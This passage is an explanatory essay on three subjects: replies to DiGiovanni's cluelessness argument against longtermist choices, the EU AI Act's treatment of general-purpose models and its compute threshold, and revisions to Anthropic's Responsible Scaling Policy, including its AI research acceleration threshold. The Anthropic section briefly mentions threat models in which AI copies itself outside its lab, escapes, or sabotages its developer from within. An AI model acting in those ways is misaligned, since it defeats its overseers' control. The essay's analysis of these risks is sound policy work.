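- **Empirical:** everyone's understanding of the total consequences of any two actions is that coarse.

If all three are true, nobody can justify preferring any action to any other on these grounds.

One entrant attacks the normative premise by comparing the altruist to a weak chess player who can barely see two moves ahead. The player has no idea what a grandmaster would do, but still has good reasons for a move that defends the king or brings a new piece into play. However, people know these are good reasons because they have seen the outcomes of many games, so the weak player has grounds to expect that a grandmaster would often approve of such moves. DiGiovanni asks only for an expectation of this kind, and altruists cannot base one on past outcomes because nobody has seen how the far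 future ends.

Another entrant accepts that people cannot put a precise value on an action's total consequences, but argues that they can still keep their best guess. A person can compare two actions by the reasons she has found, without adding up everything that might happen. For example, she has good evidence that an anti-malaria charity saves children's lives, and may know of no equally strong reason against supporting it. The essay points out that physicists are confident the sun will rise tomorrow, although they cannot rule out some unknown process that would prevent it.

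This argument is more promising, and DiGiovanni admits being relatively confused about this step and the normative premise. It works best when the known reasons are nearly all on one side. The geoengineering donor already has weighty reasons on both sides, so comparing them without a total does little to help her decide. The sunrise is also a poor comparison, because physicists understand the mechanism and have a perfect record of predicting it. Longtermists have neither advantage, and they have several times discovered considerations that made an apparently good project look harmful.

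DiGiovanni also discusses the simpler defence that best guesses only have to be slightly better than chance. A forecaster who is right 51% of the time is worth following if there is nothing else to go on. But a person's hunches about the far future may reflect her social circle or her taste in ideas more than the truth, and she has no results to check them against. Accurate forecasts of elections or wars a year ahead are some evidence that hunches can be useful, though it is hard to say how much they show about such a different question.

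### A case for ignoring the problem

One shortlisted essay defends the natural reaction that, if the argument leaves altruists with no basis for choosing, they may as well act as if it were wrong. In its example, a box holds 100 balls, each either red or blue, and a gambler who knows nothing else about the world has seen 99 of them, all red. If she began by treating every possible arrangement of colours as equally likely, she must still give the last ball a 50% chance of being blue, and nothing she sees can teach her about the balls she hasn't seen. If she began by favouring simple patterns, she is more than 99% sure that the last ball is red. The essay argues that she can reasonably favour simple patterns for practical reasons, because only then can she learn.

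It recommends a similar starting assumption for altruists, which is that the total effects of their choices are rarely enormous. Suppose the donor assumes that any one kind of effect follows a bell curve centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 10. She then hears an estimate x, whose error has a standard deviation of s. The standard formula for combining the two gives:

x × 10² / (10² + s²)

A careful trial suggests to a decision-maker that a malaria charity does 5 units of good, with an error of 1. Her new estimate is 4.95, so she has accepted nearly all of the trial's result. A speculative argument suggests that geoengineering would do 1,000 units of good in the far future, with an error of 1,000. Her new estimate for geoengineering is only 0.1. An equally speculative argument that it would do 1,000 units of harm would lower her estimate by about 0.1, so she can largely ignore both arguments.

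The calculation is sound, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on the starting figure of 10. If she raised it to 1,000, the speculative argument would move her estimate to 500. A longtermist believes that present actions might change the fate of everyone who will ever live, so it is hard to see how she could assume that large effects are so rare. The essay gives people a consistent way to stop worrying about unimagined effects in the far future, but only if they also give little weight to imagined ones. A donor who adopted it would probably choose the malaria charity.

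DiGiovanni had already objected that "ignoring the problem" is ambiguous. It could mean concentrating on near-term causes or trying to weigh every far-fetched consideration anyone can think of, and these lead to very different choices. An altruist with no impartial reason to act may still have other reasons, such as honesty or compassion, so she does lose something if she carries on as before.

### What the winning essays added

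Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that the competition received 76 essays. The judges were the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, the researcher Jesse Clifton, and DiGiovanni, whose argument the competition targeted. They awarded three ordinary prizes but not the larger one of up to $50,000, and said the essays had not significantly changed their minds.

Elliott Thornley won first place with an argument about adding more options. Suppose the geoengineering donor can also support a half-sized campaign, which would have half the effect but waste 5 units on administration. She could also toss a coin to decide between giving to the full campaign and keeping her money. The table shows the expected value of each choice:

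| Choice | Good version 20% likely | 40% likely | 70% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give to the full campaign | −20 | 0 | 30 |
| Keep the money | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Give to the half-sized campaign | −15 | −5 | 10 |
| Toss a coin between the first two | −10 | 0 | 15 |

The half-sized campaign is never the best choice. But it beats the full campaign when the probability is 20% and beats keeping the money when the probability is 70%, so comparing it with either one does not rule it out. Comparing it with the coin toss does, because the coin toss is 5 units better whatever the probability. Thornley therefore shows that someone can accept DiGiovanni's way of comparing options and still prefer one action to another.

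Thornley also proposes choosing an option that is the single best under at least one reasonable set of probabilities. Clifton thinks this is very weak support, since the same option may be terrible under another set. Aldred and Tremlett report that Clifton also doubts whether people could identify such options in practice. In the example, both the full campaign and keeping the money pass the test, so the donor's original question is still unanswered.

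Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objects that DiGiovanni's rule is too abrupt. If an action is better on 999 estimates and worse on one, the rule makes no recommendation, but if that one estimate changes to agree with the rest, the rule recommends the action. Vinding suggests measuring how strongly the estimates favour one option. One formula divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. The gift's range of −20 to 30 has a midpoint of 5 and a half-width of 25, while keeping the money is always worth 0, so the gift scores 5/25, or 0.2. The bonus raises this to 0.4, and a bonus of 20 would raise it to 1.

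This lets a small advantage count for something, as it seems it should. But Clifton worries that the ends of the ranges are hopelessly vague, and the score depends on them. If the donor's highest estimate were 10 instead of 30, the gift's score would fall from 0.2 to about −0.33. Vinding's measure is useful only if people can set the limits of their uncertainty with some care.

The other second-place essay, by an author using the name Impartial Partially, defends a version of bracketing, which means setting aside the consequences one is clueless about and deciding by the rest. In this version, the donor considers each affected person separately and prefers an action if, as far as she can tell, it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Aldred and Tremlett report that DiGiovanni liked the approach but doubted it would give much guidance, because even a malaria charity seems good for some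 people in the far future and bad for others.

### How far the argument reaches

The empirical premise covers every pair of actions, which is more than the evidence supports. Jim Buhler argues in *The Train to Arbitraryland* that a person could justify an impartial choice in at least some contrived situations, and finds it unclear where understanding becomes too coarse to trust. But the premise looks hard to deny for a gift meant to improve the very long-term future through the climate and world politics.

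West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, treats unawareness as a shortage of thinking time. A person may know the relevant facts without having worked out everything that follows from them, and West argues that people can estimate and limit the resulting error. This fits an oversight like the conservationist's failure to ask what else her moth might eat. It fits the medieval longtermist less well, because more thinking could not have supplied the results of experiments that nobody had done.

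DiGiovanni argues that unawareness makes comparisons impossible only when they depend on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing details. It therefore doesn't rule out ordinary planning, even though engineers also overlook things. People can trust their judgement when they understand the main causes at work and have often succeeded in similar cases.

Both conditions hold fairly well for flood safety. Engineers know what happens when water rises above a wall, and staff at the Thames Barrier have been closing its gates since the 1980s. In the example of the reserved land, the planner needed only a very rough probability to choose. She could still miss something important, as earlier builders missed the value of saltmarsh, but that would rarely make it a mistake to protect London from flooding.

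She can say this because she has limited her aim. She could not say whether a safer London would make the next million years better, and the donor faces the same difficulty. The donor could also set a limit, and judge the geoengineering campaign by its effects on people over the next fifty years. An impartial altruist will object that fifty years is an arbitrary place to stop. It is, but the Thames plan also stops at an arbitrary point, the end of this century, and is still useful to the people behind the walls.

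## The EU AI Act and general-purpose AI

The European Commission, which drafts the European Union's laws, proposed an AI Act in April 2021. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then had to agree on a text, which took three years. ChatGPT appeared about halfway through, so lawmakers encountered an important new idea while they could still easily change the law.

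### Sorting AI by its purpose

The Commission proposed what a European Parliament summary called a "single future-proof definition of AI", and sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use. It wanted to ban a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. Companies selling AI for a list of high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, would have to manage the risks and document how the system worked. Chatbot providers would have to make clear to users that they were dealing with a machine, and most other systems would face no new duties.

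The proposal defined a system's intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", judged by the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider is usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. CEE Legal Matters, a legal news site, traces the idea to EU product safety law. It suits a lift, whose maker knows what it is for, but not a language model that can translate a letter, mark an essay or rank job applicants, depending on what the user types.

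Such models already existed. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, point to GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. It resembled earlier models but was larger, and it could learn a new task from a few examples. Researchers at Stanford University popularised the term "foundation model" for systems of this kind only in August 2021. The Commission therefore overlooked an idea known to some specialists but few other people.

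### From an exemption to a separate category

Slovenia chaired the Council's talks on the AI Act in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released. Its draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), added that general-purpose AI systems "shall not be considered as having an intended purpose". Selling such a system would therefore have triggered none of the Act's duties. Anyone who gave the system a high-risk purpose would have become its provider. A small firm that built a recruitment tool on a large company's model would have been responsible for training data it had never seen, while the large company would only have had to cooperate "as appropriate".

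France took over the talks and reversed this in May 2022, as Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) reports. The French draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil établissant des règles* (2022), defined a general-purpose system as one "intended by the provider to perform generally applicable functions", such as translation or answering questions. If people might use the system in a high-risk way, its provider would have to meet several of the requirements for high-risk systems. A provider could avoid these requirements by ruling out every high-risk use in the instructions, as long as it acted in good faith and had no good reason to expect misuse.

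BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, objected to a later Council draft, arguing that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". The objection is partly right, because a developer can hardly assess the risks of uses it has not chosen. But only the developer can examine how it trained the model, so exempting it would leave nobody able to assess the model's risks properly.

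OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Six days later, the Council adopted its official position (*Council of EU*, 2022). The Council kept general-purpose systems in the law but left the Commission to work out later how the high-risk requirements should apply to them.

Parliament went further in 2023. An April negotiating draft, *Compromise Proposal on GPAI* (2023), called for extensive testing for "unforeseen vulnerabilities". In June Parliament backed new duties for foundation models, which it defined as models "trained on broad data at scale" that people can adapt to "a wide range of distinctive tasks" (quoted by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, 2023). Unlike the Council's rules, which depended on how someone might use a finished system, these duties applied to the model before anyone had built a product with it.

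Negotiators combined the two approaches in late 2023. The terms changed noticeably between a note of 28 November, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), and a draft of 6 December, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023):

| | 28 November | 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation that puts a model in the top category | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
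| Reach that counts as a significant market impact | 10,000 business users | No figure in the main test |
| Harm that counts as a systemic risk | "potential to cause serious negative impact" | "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" |
| Reason for concern about the top category | Outputs "may not be known and understood" on release | This wording is gone |

The final Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", as quoted in *General-purpose AI models* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. The definition does not mention the provider's intended purpose, which negotiators had replaced with the model's abilities.

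### Why the law counts computation

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Open models have some exemptions. If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must also test it, assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and tampering.

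A model falls into this second group if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. This standard rises with the technology, so it doesn't have to be rewritten each year. But it compares models with one another instead of measuring danger, so an old model can fall below the standard when better ones appear, without becoming any safer.

Ability is hard to measure, so the Act uses the amount of computation in training as a proxy. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, officials presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations (basic calculations such as additions or multiplications). The provider can then try to show that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model trained with less computation as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as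 the size of its training data, which Springlex's *Annex XIII* (2024) lists.

Engineers can estimate a training run's computation before it starts. A standard rule of thumb is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters would cross the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. Before a company has a model to test, it can therefore know that the duties will apply.

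Computation was also a reasonable guide to a model's capabilities. Kolt and colleagues explain that a model's average prediction error falls predictably as developers use more computation, data and parameters. The specific capabilities that come with lower error are much harder to predict. The Act's preamble accordingly calls computation only "one of the relevant approximations" for capabilities.

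The exact threshold looks more like a judgement than a scientific finding. The first draft used the same figure as an American executive order issued a month earlier, and negotiators then divided it by ten. By outside estimates, training GPT-4, the best-known model of the time, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so only the lower threshold covered it.

### How the shortcut has weakened

The threshold applies to computation that developers use to improve a model before release. Since 2024, companies have also improved results by letting models reason at length before they answer. Kolt and colleagues report that this has given models qualitatively new abilities. For example, OpenAI's o3 solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, compared with 2% for earlier models. Some of that gain presumably came from extra training, which counts toward the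 threshold. But a model's training total stays the same whether a customer lets it work for a minute or a week.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, causes a different problem. Suppose a company has a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, which took 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. It then trains a model a tenth of that size:

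| Step | Operations |
|---|---|
| Train the small model on 10 trillion ordinary tokens | 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Have the large model write 1 trillion tokens (2 operations per parameter per token) | 0.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Train the small model on those tokens | 0.12 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| **Total** | **1.72 × 10<sup>24</sup>** |

Under the preamble, the compute used to generate training data counts toward the total, so all three steps are included. The total is only about a sixth of the threshold, although the small model may have learned much of what the large one can do. The result would be different if officials also counted the compute used to train the large model, but the preamble does not clearly call for that.

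AI agents make the shortcut even less reliable. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it take many steps towards a goal, for example by browsing websites or running programs. If one company uses a model to summarise letters and another uses the same model to move money between accounts, the dangers differ greatly even though the training figure is the same. The negotiators had anticipated this, as the draft of 6 December lists autonomy and access to tools among the things that affect systemic risk.

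A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. Kolt and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to 2024. At that rate, a company that had just reached the threshold at the end of 2023 would be training models with 64 to 125 times as much computation by the end of 2026. The threshold can then cover models that are not among the most advanced, yet miss a capable distilled model trained with less computation.

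The Thames planners chose a better kind of trigger when they counted how often the barrier closed, because closures rise whatever makes the water higher. Training computation is only one cause of an AI system's abilities, so it misses changes that come from the others. (AI companies' own safety policies more often set thresholds by what a model can do.)

### How officials have used their powers to revise the law

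The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a binding measure that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. The Act requires it to do so when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", but the Commission's consolidated text of July 2026 still has 10<sup>25</sup>. On a question-and-answer page, the Commission says it will clarify how it classifies models, using research by its own scientists. Kolt and colleagues point out that laws like this rarely specify what information should prompt a change, which they think may be an advantage because nobody can list every contingency. The omission also makes it easy for officials to put off a decision.

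Codes of practice are more flexible still. Experts draw them up with companies and other groups, and a company can follow one to show that it is meeting its duties. The Commission published the code for general-purpose models in July 2025, about two months after the Act's deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Under the code, companies with the most advanced models must assess the risks of cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other risks and test each model with the kinds of tools its users are likely to have. These requirements partly make up for the weakness of the computation threshold, but only for models that officials have already put in the top group.

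Article 112 of the Act also requires the European Commission to review the lists of high-risk and banned uses once a year, and to evaluate much of the rest of the Act by August 2028 and every four years after that. The Act came into force in August 2024, but the Commission did not adopt its first annual report until May 2026.

The largest revision so far required a new law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026). According to the law firm Cooley, it came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. Those rules will now apply to stand-alone systems from December 2027 and to AI built into products from August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association. The new law also gives the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a larger role in enforcement (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

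Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so the delay reflects little new knowledge about AI. It also means, oddly, that the duties based on intended purpose, which the Commission designed in 2021, do not yet apply, while the duties for general-purpose models, added late in the negotiations, have applied since August 2025.

The omnibus also responds to events by banning AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose and systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. Lawmakers cited the widespread use of "nudification" apps. They already had the necessary concept in 2021, since the first proposal required people to label deepfakes, but they had not treated this use as something to prohibit.

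As with the ozone treaty, officials can adjust a number fairly quickly but need a fresh agreement to add something new.

### Effects that nobody can reasonably foresee

The Act defines systemic risk partly by "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm. Kolt and colleagues object that this largely ignores how risks arise in complex systems, where many parts interact and a small fault can spread in ways nobody predicted. A defect in one widely used model could appear in thousands of products at once, and those products may be connected to power grids or financial markets. The definition would then leave out the surprises that matter most.

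The wording makes sense because a company cannot reduce a risk that nobody could have foreseen, and fining it for failing to would be unfair. The Act also depends less on foresight than this phrase suggests. A model above the threshold goes into the top group even if nobody can name a harm it might cause, and a risk can also count as systemic if it significantly affects the EU market because of the model's reach. An unforeseen harm counts as an actual one once it happens, and the provider must then report serious incidents.

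This protection works only if people have time to react. If a harm doubles every week, waiting ten weeks for better evidence makes it about a thousand times larger. Kolt and colleagues therefore want regulators to act on incomplete evidence when a risk could spread quickly, because delay may multiply the damage, while the burden of extra safeguards is usually more limited. Such risks are hard to recognise early, and many worrying test results will turn out to be harmless.

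In the last days of the talks, negotiators dropped the phrase about outputs that "may not be known and understood". As a catch-all, it would have given officials a clearer basis for asking how a company would notice and stop an effect it had not predicted, though it would not have specified what companies should look for.

### Foresight or luck

One reading is that the law adapted before it passed, since the Council named general-purpose AI a year before ChatGPT was released and dropped the exemption for such AI six months before ChatGPT came out. Another is that ChatGPT happened to appear in time for legislators to fix the law. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that the popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems surprised EU legislators in 2023, and the rules on systemic risk came only after that.

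The drafts support each reading for a different idea. Before ChatGPT, lawmakers understood that an AI system might have no fixed purpose, but they still regulated it as a possible part of a high-risk product. They had not written rules for dangers that come from a model's abilities, regardless of the purpose it is sold for. The high-risk list covers uses such as recruitment, but not asking a chatbot for help making a biological weapon. The Council's position of December 2022 would probably have missed this danger, which the final Act covers.

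Parliament might have added such rules without ChatGPT, since researchers were already writing about foundation models. Lawmakers would probably also have amended an Act passed in 2022 before long. They agreed the omnibus less than eight months after the Commission proposed it, whereas Britain took six years to amend its first electricity law. But the omnibus mostly relaxed duties, and adding new ones for powerful companies would probably have taken longer. Luck may therefore have given Europe these rules a few years earlier, which is a long time in such a fast-changing field.

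The slow negotiations had unplanned option value, but lawmakers could not count on the next surprise arriving before they finished. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, six weeks after the Act came into force.

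## Anthropic's safety policy and the levels it left undefined

European lawmakers had no procedure for handling a new idea that arrived during negotiations. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, tried to create one for itself. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary promises about when it would train and release more powerful AI. The policy left the highest danger levels undefined, and Anthropic promised to define them as its models approached them.

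### A promise to define the next level

The policy covers catastrophes, which Anthropic (2023) described as large-scale devastation caused directly by an AI model, such as thousands of deaths. Its AI safety levels (ASLs) were loosely based on the US government's levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs:

| Level | What a model can do | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe, like a chess program | None |
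| ASL-2 | Show early signs of danger, such as unreliable information about biological weapons | Basic security, and tests for signs of ASL-3 |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or pass half of a set of tests of acting alone | Security that criminals are unlikely to defeat, and release only if experts cannot get dangerous help from the model |
| ASL-4 and above | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

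Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. It promised to test new models every three months and whenever their effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computation needed to train a model of the same ability without any improvement in training methods. Anthropic aimed for the tests to give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from real danger, so that a model that narrowly avoided a warning would be tested again before it used up that margin. If a model triggered a warning before the next level's protections were ready, the company would pause training.

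Anthropic did not define every safety level in 2023 because it thought a full set of definitions would soon be out of date. Instead, it committed to "define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models", and to define ASL-5 before training ASL-4 models. A laboratory can plan for the most dangerous germs because they already exist, but nobody had built an ASL-4 system, so Anthropic compared its task to "building the airplane while flying it".

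Anthropic didn't yet know what to measure for ASL-4, so it set a deadline for working that out. The Thames planners, by contrast, could name the water levels that would trigger their next step. Anthropic's plan assumed that dangers would arrive in order, so a new kind of danger that appeared before ASL-3 would not have triggered the deadline.

Anthropic published some guesses about ASL-4: AI might become the main source of a national security threat, a model might be able to survive and copy itself in the outside world, or a stolen model might greatly help a malicious AI developer. Anthropic warned that the final version would probably look very different.

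### What the revisions changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a log of every revision up to July 2026, the latest version:

| Version | Main changes | Anthropic's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI development. An early ability to survive and copy itself now led to more tests, not automatically to stronger protections. Dropped the fixed tests and sixfold margin, and allowed six months between full assessments | Early self-copying did not justify ASL-3 protections, fixed tests went out of date, and three months was too rushed |
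| 2.1, March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping states develop weapons, and split the AI research threshold in two. Dropped the promise to define the next level in advance | Dangerous abilities do not come in neat levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | The main threats at that level did not depend on theft by the few employees capable of it |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Replaced lists of protections for future levels with a demand for strong arguments that a model is safe. Separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Added regular risk reports | Fixed lists were "overly rigid", and a company that paused alone might let less careful rivals set the pace |
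| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Reworded the AI research threshold twice and the one for new biological and chemical weapons once. Let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews | The old wording was unclear or did not match the threat |

Some of these changes support the decision to leave the later levels undefined. Anthropic defined the self-copying threshold in 2023 partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more, and a year later it thought the threshold was too low. If it had also defined ASL-4 in 2023, it would probably have had more to correct.

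Anthropic made other changes after lapses in following its policy. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin. It judged the risk to have been minimal, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better ways to check that it was following them.

Anthropic's reason for dropping its original promise seems sound. It had learned that dangers do not fall into a single sequence of levels, and the policy was supposed to allow for such discoveries. But Anthropic also gave up the deadline, which required it to define the next danger before training a model that might pose it. It now promised only to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its protections.

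In 2023 Anthropic said that other companies' dangerous models would not excuse dangerous models of its own. In the 2026 rewrite, it says it cannot promise to meet its strictest recommendations alone. If it is clearly ahead of its rivals, it is committed to delaying a highly capable model until it has a strong case for safety. If all its rivals with such models have strong protections, it must delay until it can match them. It may pause in other situations but has not promised to.

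Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI cautiously welcomed the rewrite in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They say that honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company will not follow, but they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also note that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

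Their point about honesty is fair, but people outside the company had relied on the old promise because keeping it might hurt the company. Anthropic can change the policy with its board's approval after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Overall, the revisions have loosened Anthropic's promises to stop and strengthened its promises to publish.

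### When AI speeds up AI research

The threshold for AI research shows how much a concept can change as people try to define it. In 2023 Anthropic mentioned the danger mainly as something a thief could exploit. By October 2024 it worried that AI might advance faster than anyone could assess the risks. In 2025 it linked the lower of its two research thresholds to AI systems sabotaging the company from within. By July 2026 it wanted the threshold to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI helps build better AI, which then does the same. The basic idea existed in 2023, but not in a form that anyone could test.

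Under the July 2026 wording, Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets it if three conditions hold:

- The company must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research.
- It must be plausible that automated research is a substantial cause.
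- If the trend continues, it must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

Anthropic explains "double" with an example. If the company triples both the computation it uses and the efficiency of its methods in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it makes two normal years of progress in one, so effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9).

If computation still only triples, better methods must provide the other 27-fold. Because 27 = 3 × 3 × 3, the researchers must make three years' worth of improvements in a year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that they also need computation for experiments. If labour (L) and experimental computation (C) matter equally, a simple model is:

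rate of improvement ∝ √(L × C)

AI would have to provide the equivalent of nine times as much labour to triple the rate of progress without more experimental computation. Cotra gives a range of four to nine, then raises the estimate to about ten because faster progress uses up the easier improvements sooner. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a figure of about twelve.

By the same formula, doubling researchers' productivity would speed up overall progress by only about 20%. The February 2026 version, which referred to compressing two years of progress into one, could be read as meaning a doubling of either productivity or the overall rate of progress. After readers pointed out the ambiguity, Anthropic clarified in April that it did not mean productivity.

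### Two estimates and a private report

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of the two research thresholds then in force. It added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective judgement than the company would like. Its risk report that month relied partly on a survey of staff. In a May review of the report, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but only because of evidence other than the survey. It criticised the survey's small sample and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

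In the public version of its next report, in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

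METR also published its own estimate on 5 November. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

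The main public evidence is an index of test scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR's staff guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), they were confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration.

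A threshold of 2 lies well inside the main interval, so the answer depends on how sure the company has to be:

| Rule | Result with an estimate of 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
|---|---|
| Act unless the data rule out a doubling | Act now |
| Act when the best estimate reaches 2 | Not yet |
| Act only when the data rule out anything less than a doubling | Wait until the best estimate reaches about 2.5 |

The last figure is based on the assumption that the interval stays the same relative to the estimate. The policy does not specify which rule applies. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

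In the prospectus for its public share offering, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended version on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ..." rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, in a technical report, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other where the research is heading.

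### Acting on an expectation

A trigger based on expected progress can give people time to prepare. London's planners also have to begin work on a new barrier before the old one fails. If Anthropic had waited for firm evidence of a doubling, it might not have had protections ready in time for the models that required them.

However, outsiders cannot easily check an expectation. Anyone can count how often the Thames Barrier closes, but only Anthropic can see all its unreleased models and its plans for the next ones. It gave METR unusual access but kept the right to redact any non-public information from the published assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because the evidence might help other developers speed up. This may be a good reason,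 but it means the public is least likely to see the evidence when the danger is greatest.

Comparison with a world without AI assistance is also hard, because nobody can observe that world. In July Anthropic considered a case in which AI greatly sped up research while other causes slowed it down, so that overall progress stayed the same. It decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the trend might continue. It acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

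Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude from tests of public models that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. One sensible remedy, mentioned in Anthropic's policy, is to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that call for milder protections. A false alarm would then be less disruptive, so the company could act on weaker evidence.

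Under the 2023 policy, a model that triggered a warning without the necessary protections in place would have led to a pause. Meeting the present threshold does not automatically stop anything. Anthropic has promised ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development and tests of its models' behaviour. It must also get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers models past the threshold. Critics therefore worry that Anthropic decides both when it has reached the threshold and what should happen next.

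### Shocks beyond one company

Even a well-defined threshold covers only what one company does with its own models. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) examines policies from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and finds them "strong at local gating" but "weak at global adaptability". A company knows which tests should delay a release, but it has no agreed response if, for example, a cyberattack disables the safety systems of biological laboratories, or a model escapes but cannot improve itself. Power companies, hospitals, governments and rival developers would all have to act, possibly without having discussed how beforehand.

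Mengesha thinks companies have reasons to keep their plans vague. A precise trigger gives them less room to bargain with regulators, and a false alarm damages their credibility. They would also bear most of the cost of preparing for a crisis, but everyone would share the benefit. In experiments on climate cooperation, players knew that crossing a threshold would cause a disaster, but they contributed much less to preventing it when they were unsure where the threshold was. A dispute over whether a speed-up is closer to 1.1 or 2.9 could easily have the same effect on AI companies.

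Mengesha proposes a public register of planned responses to possible crises. A government body would publish scenarios, and companies and public agencies would file plans stating what would trigger them to act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. Officials could then find gaps and conflicts before a crisis. Some participants might post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

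This register is untested, and somebody would still have to think of each scenario. But agreed ways to share warnings and make joint decisions can help in a crisis the register doesn't list. Mengesha compares them with the international rules that require countries to report disease outbreaks quickly, which also apply to diseases nobody has identified yet. The description of company policies as containing firm promises to halt fits older versions of Anthropic's policy better than the current one.

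### Who should fill in the blanks

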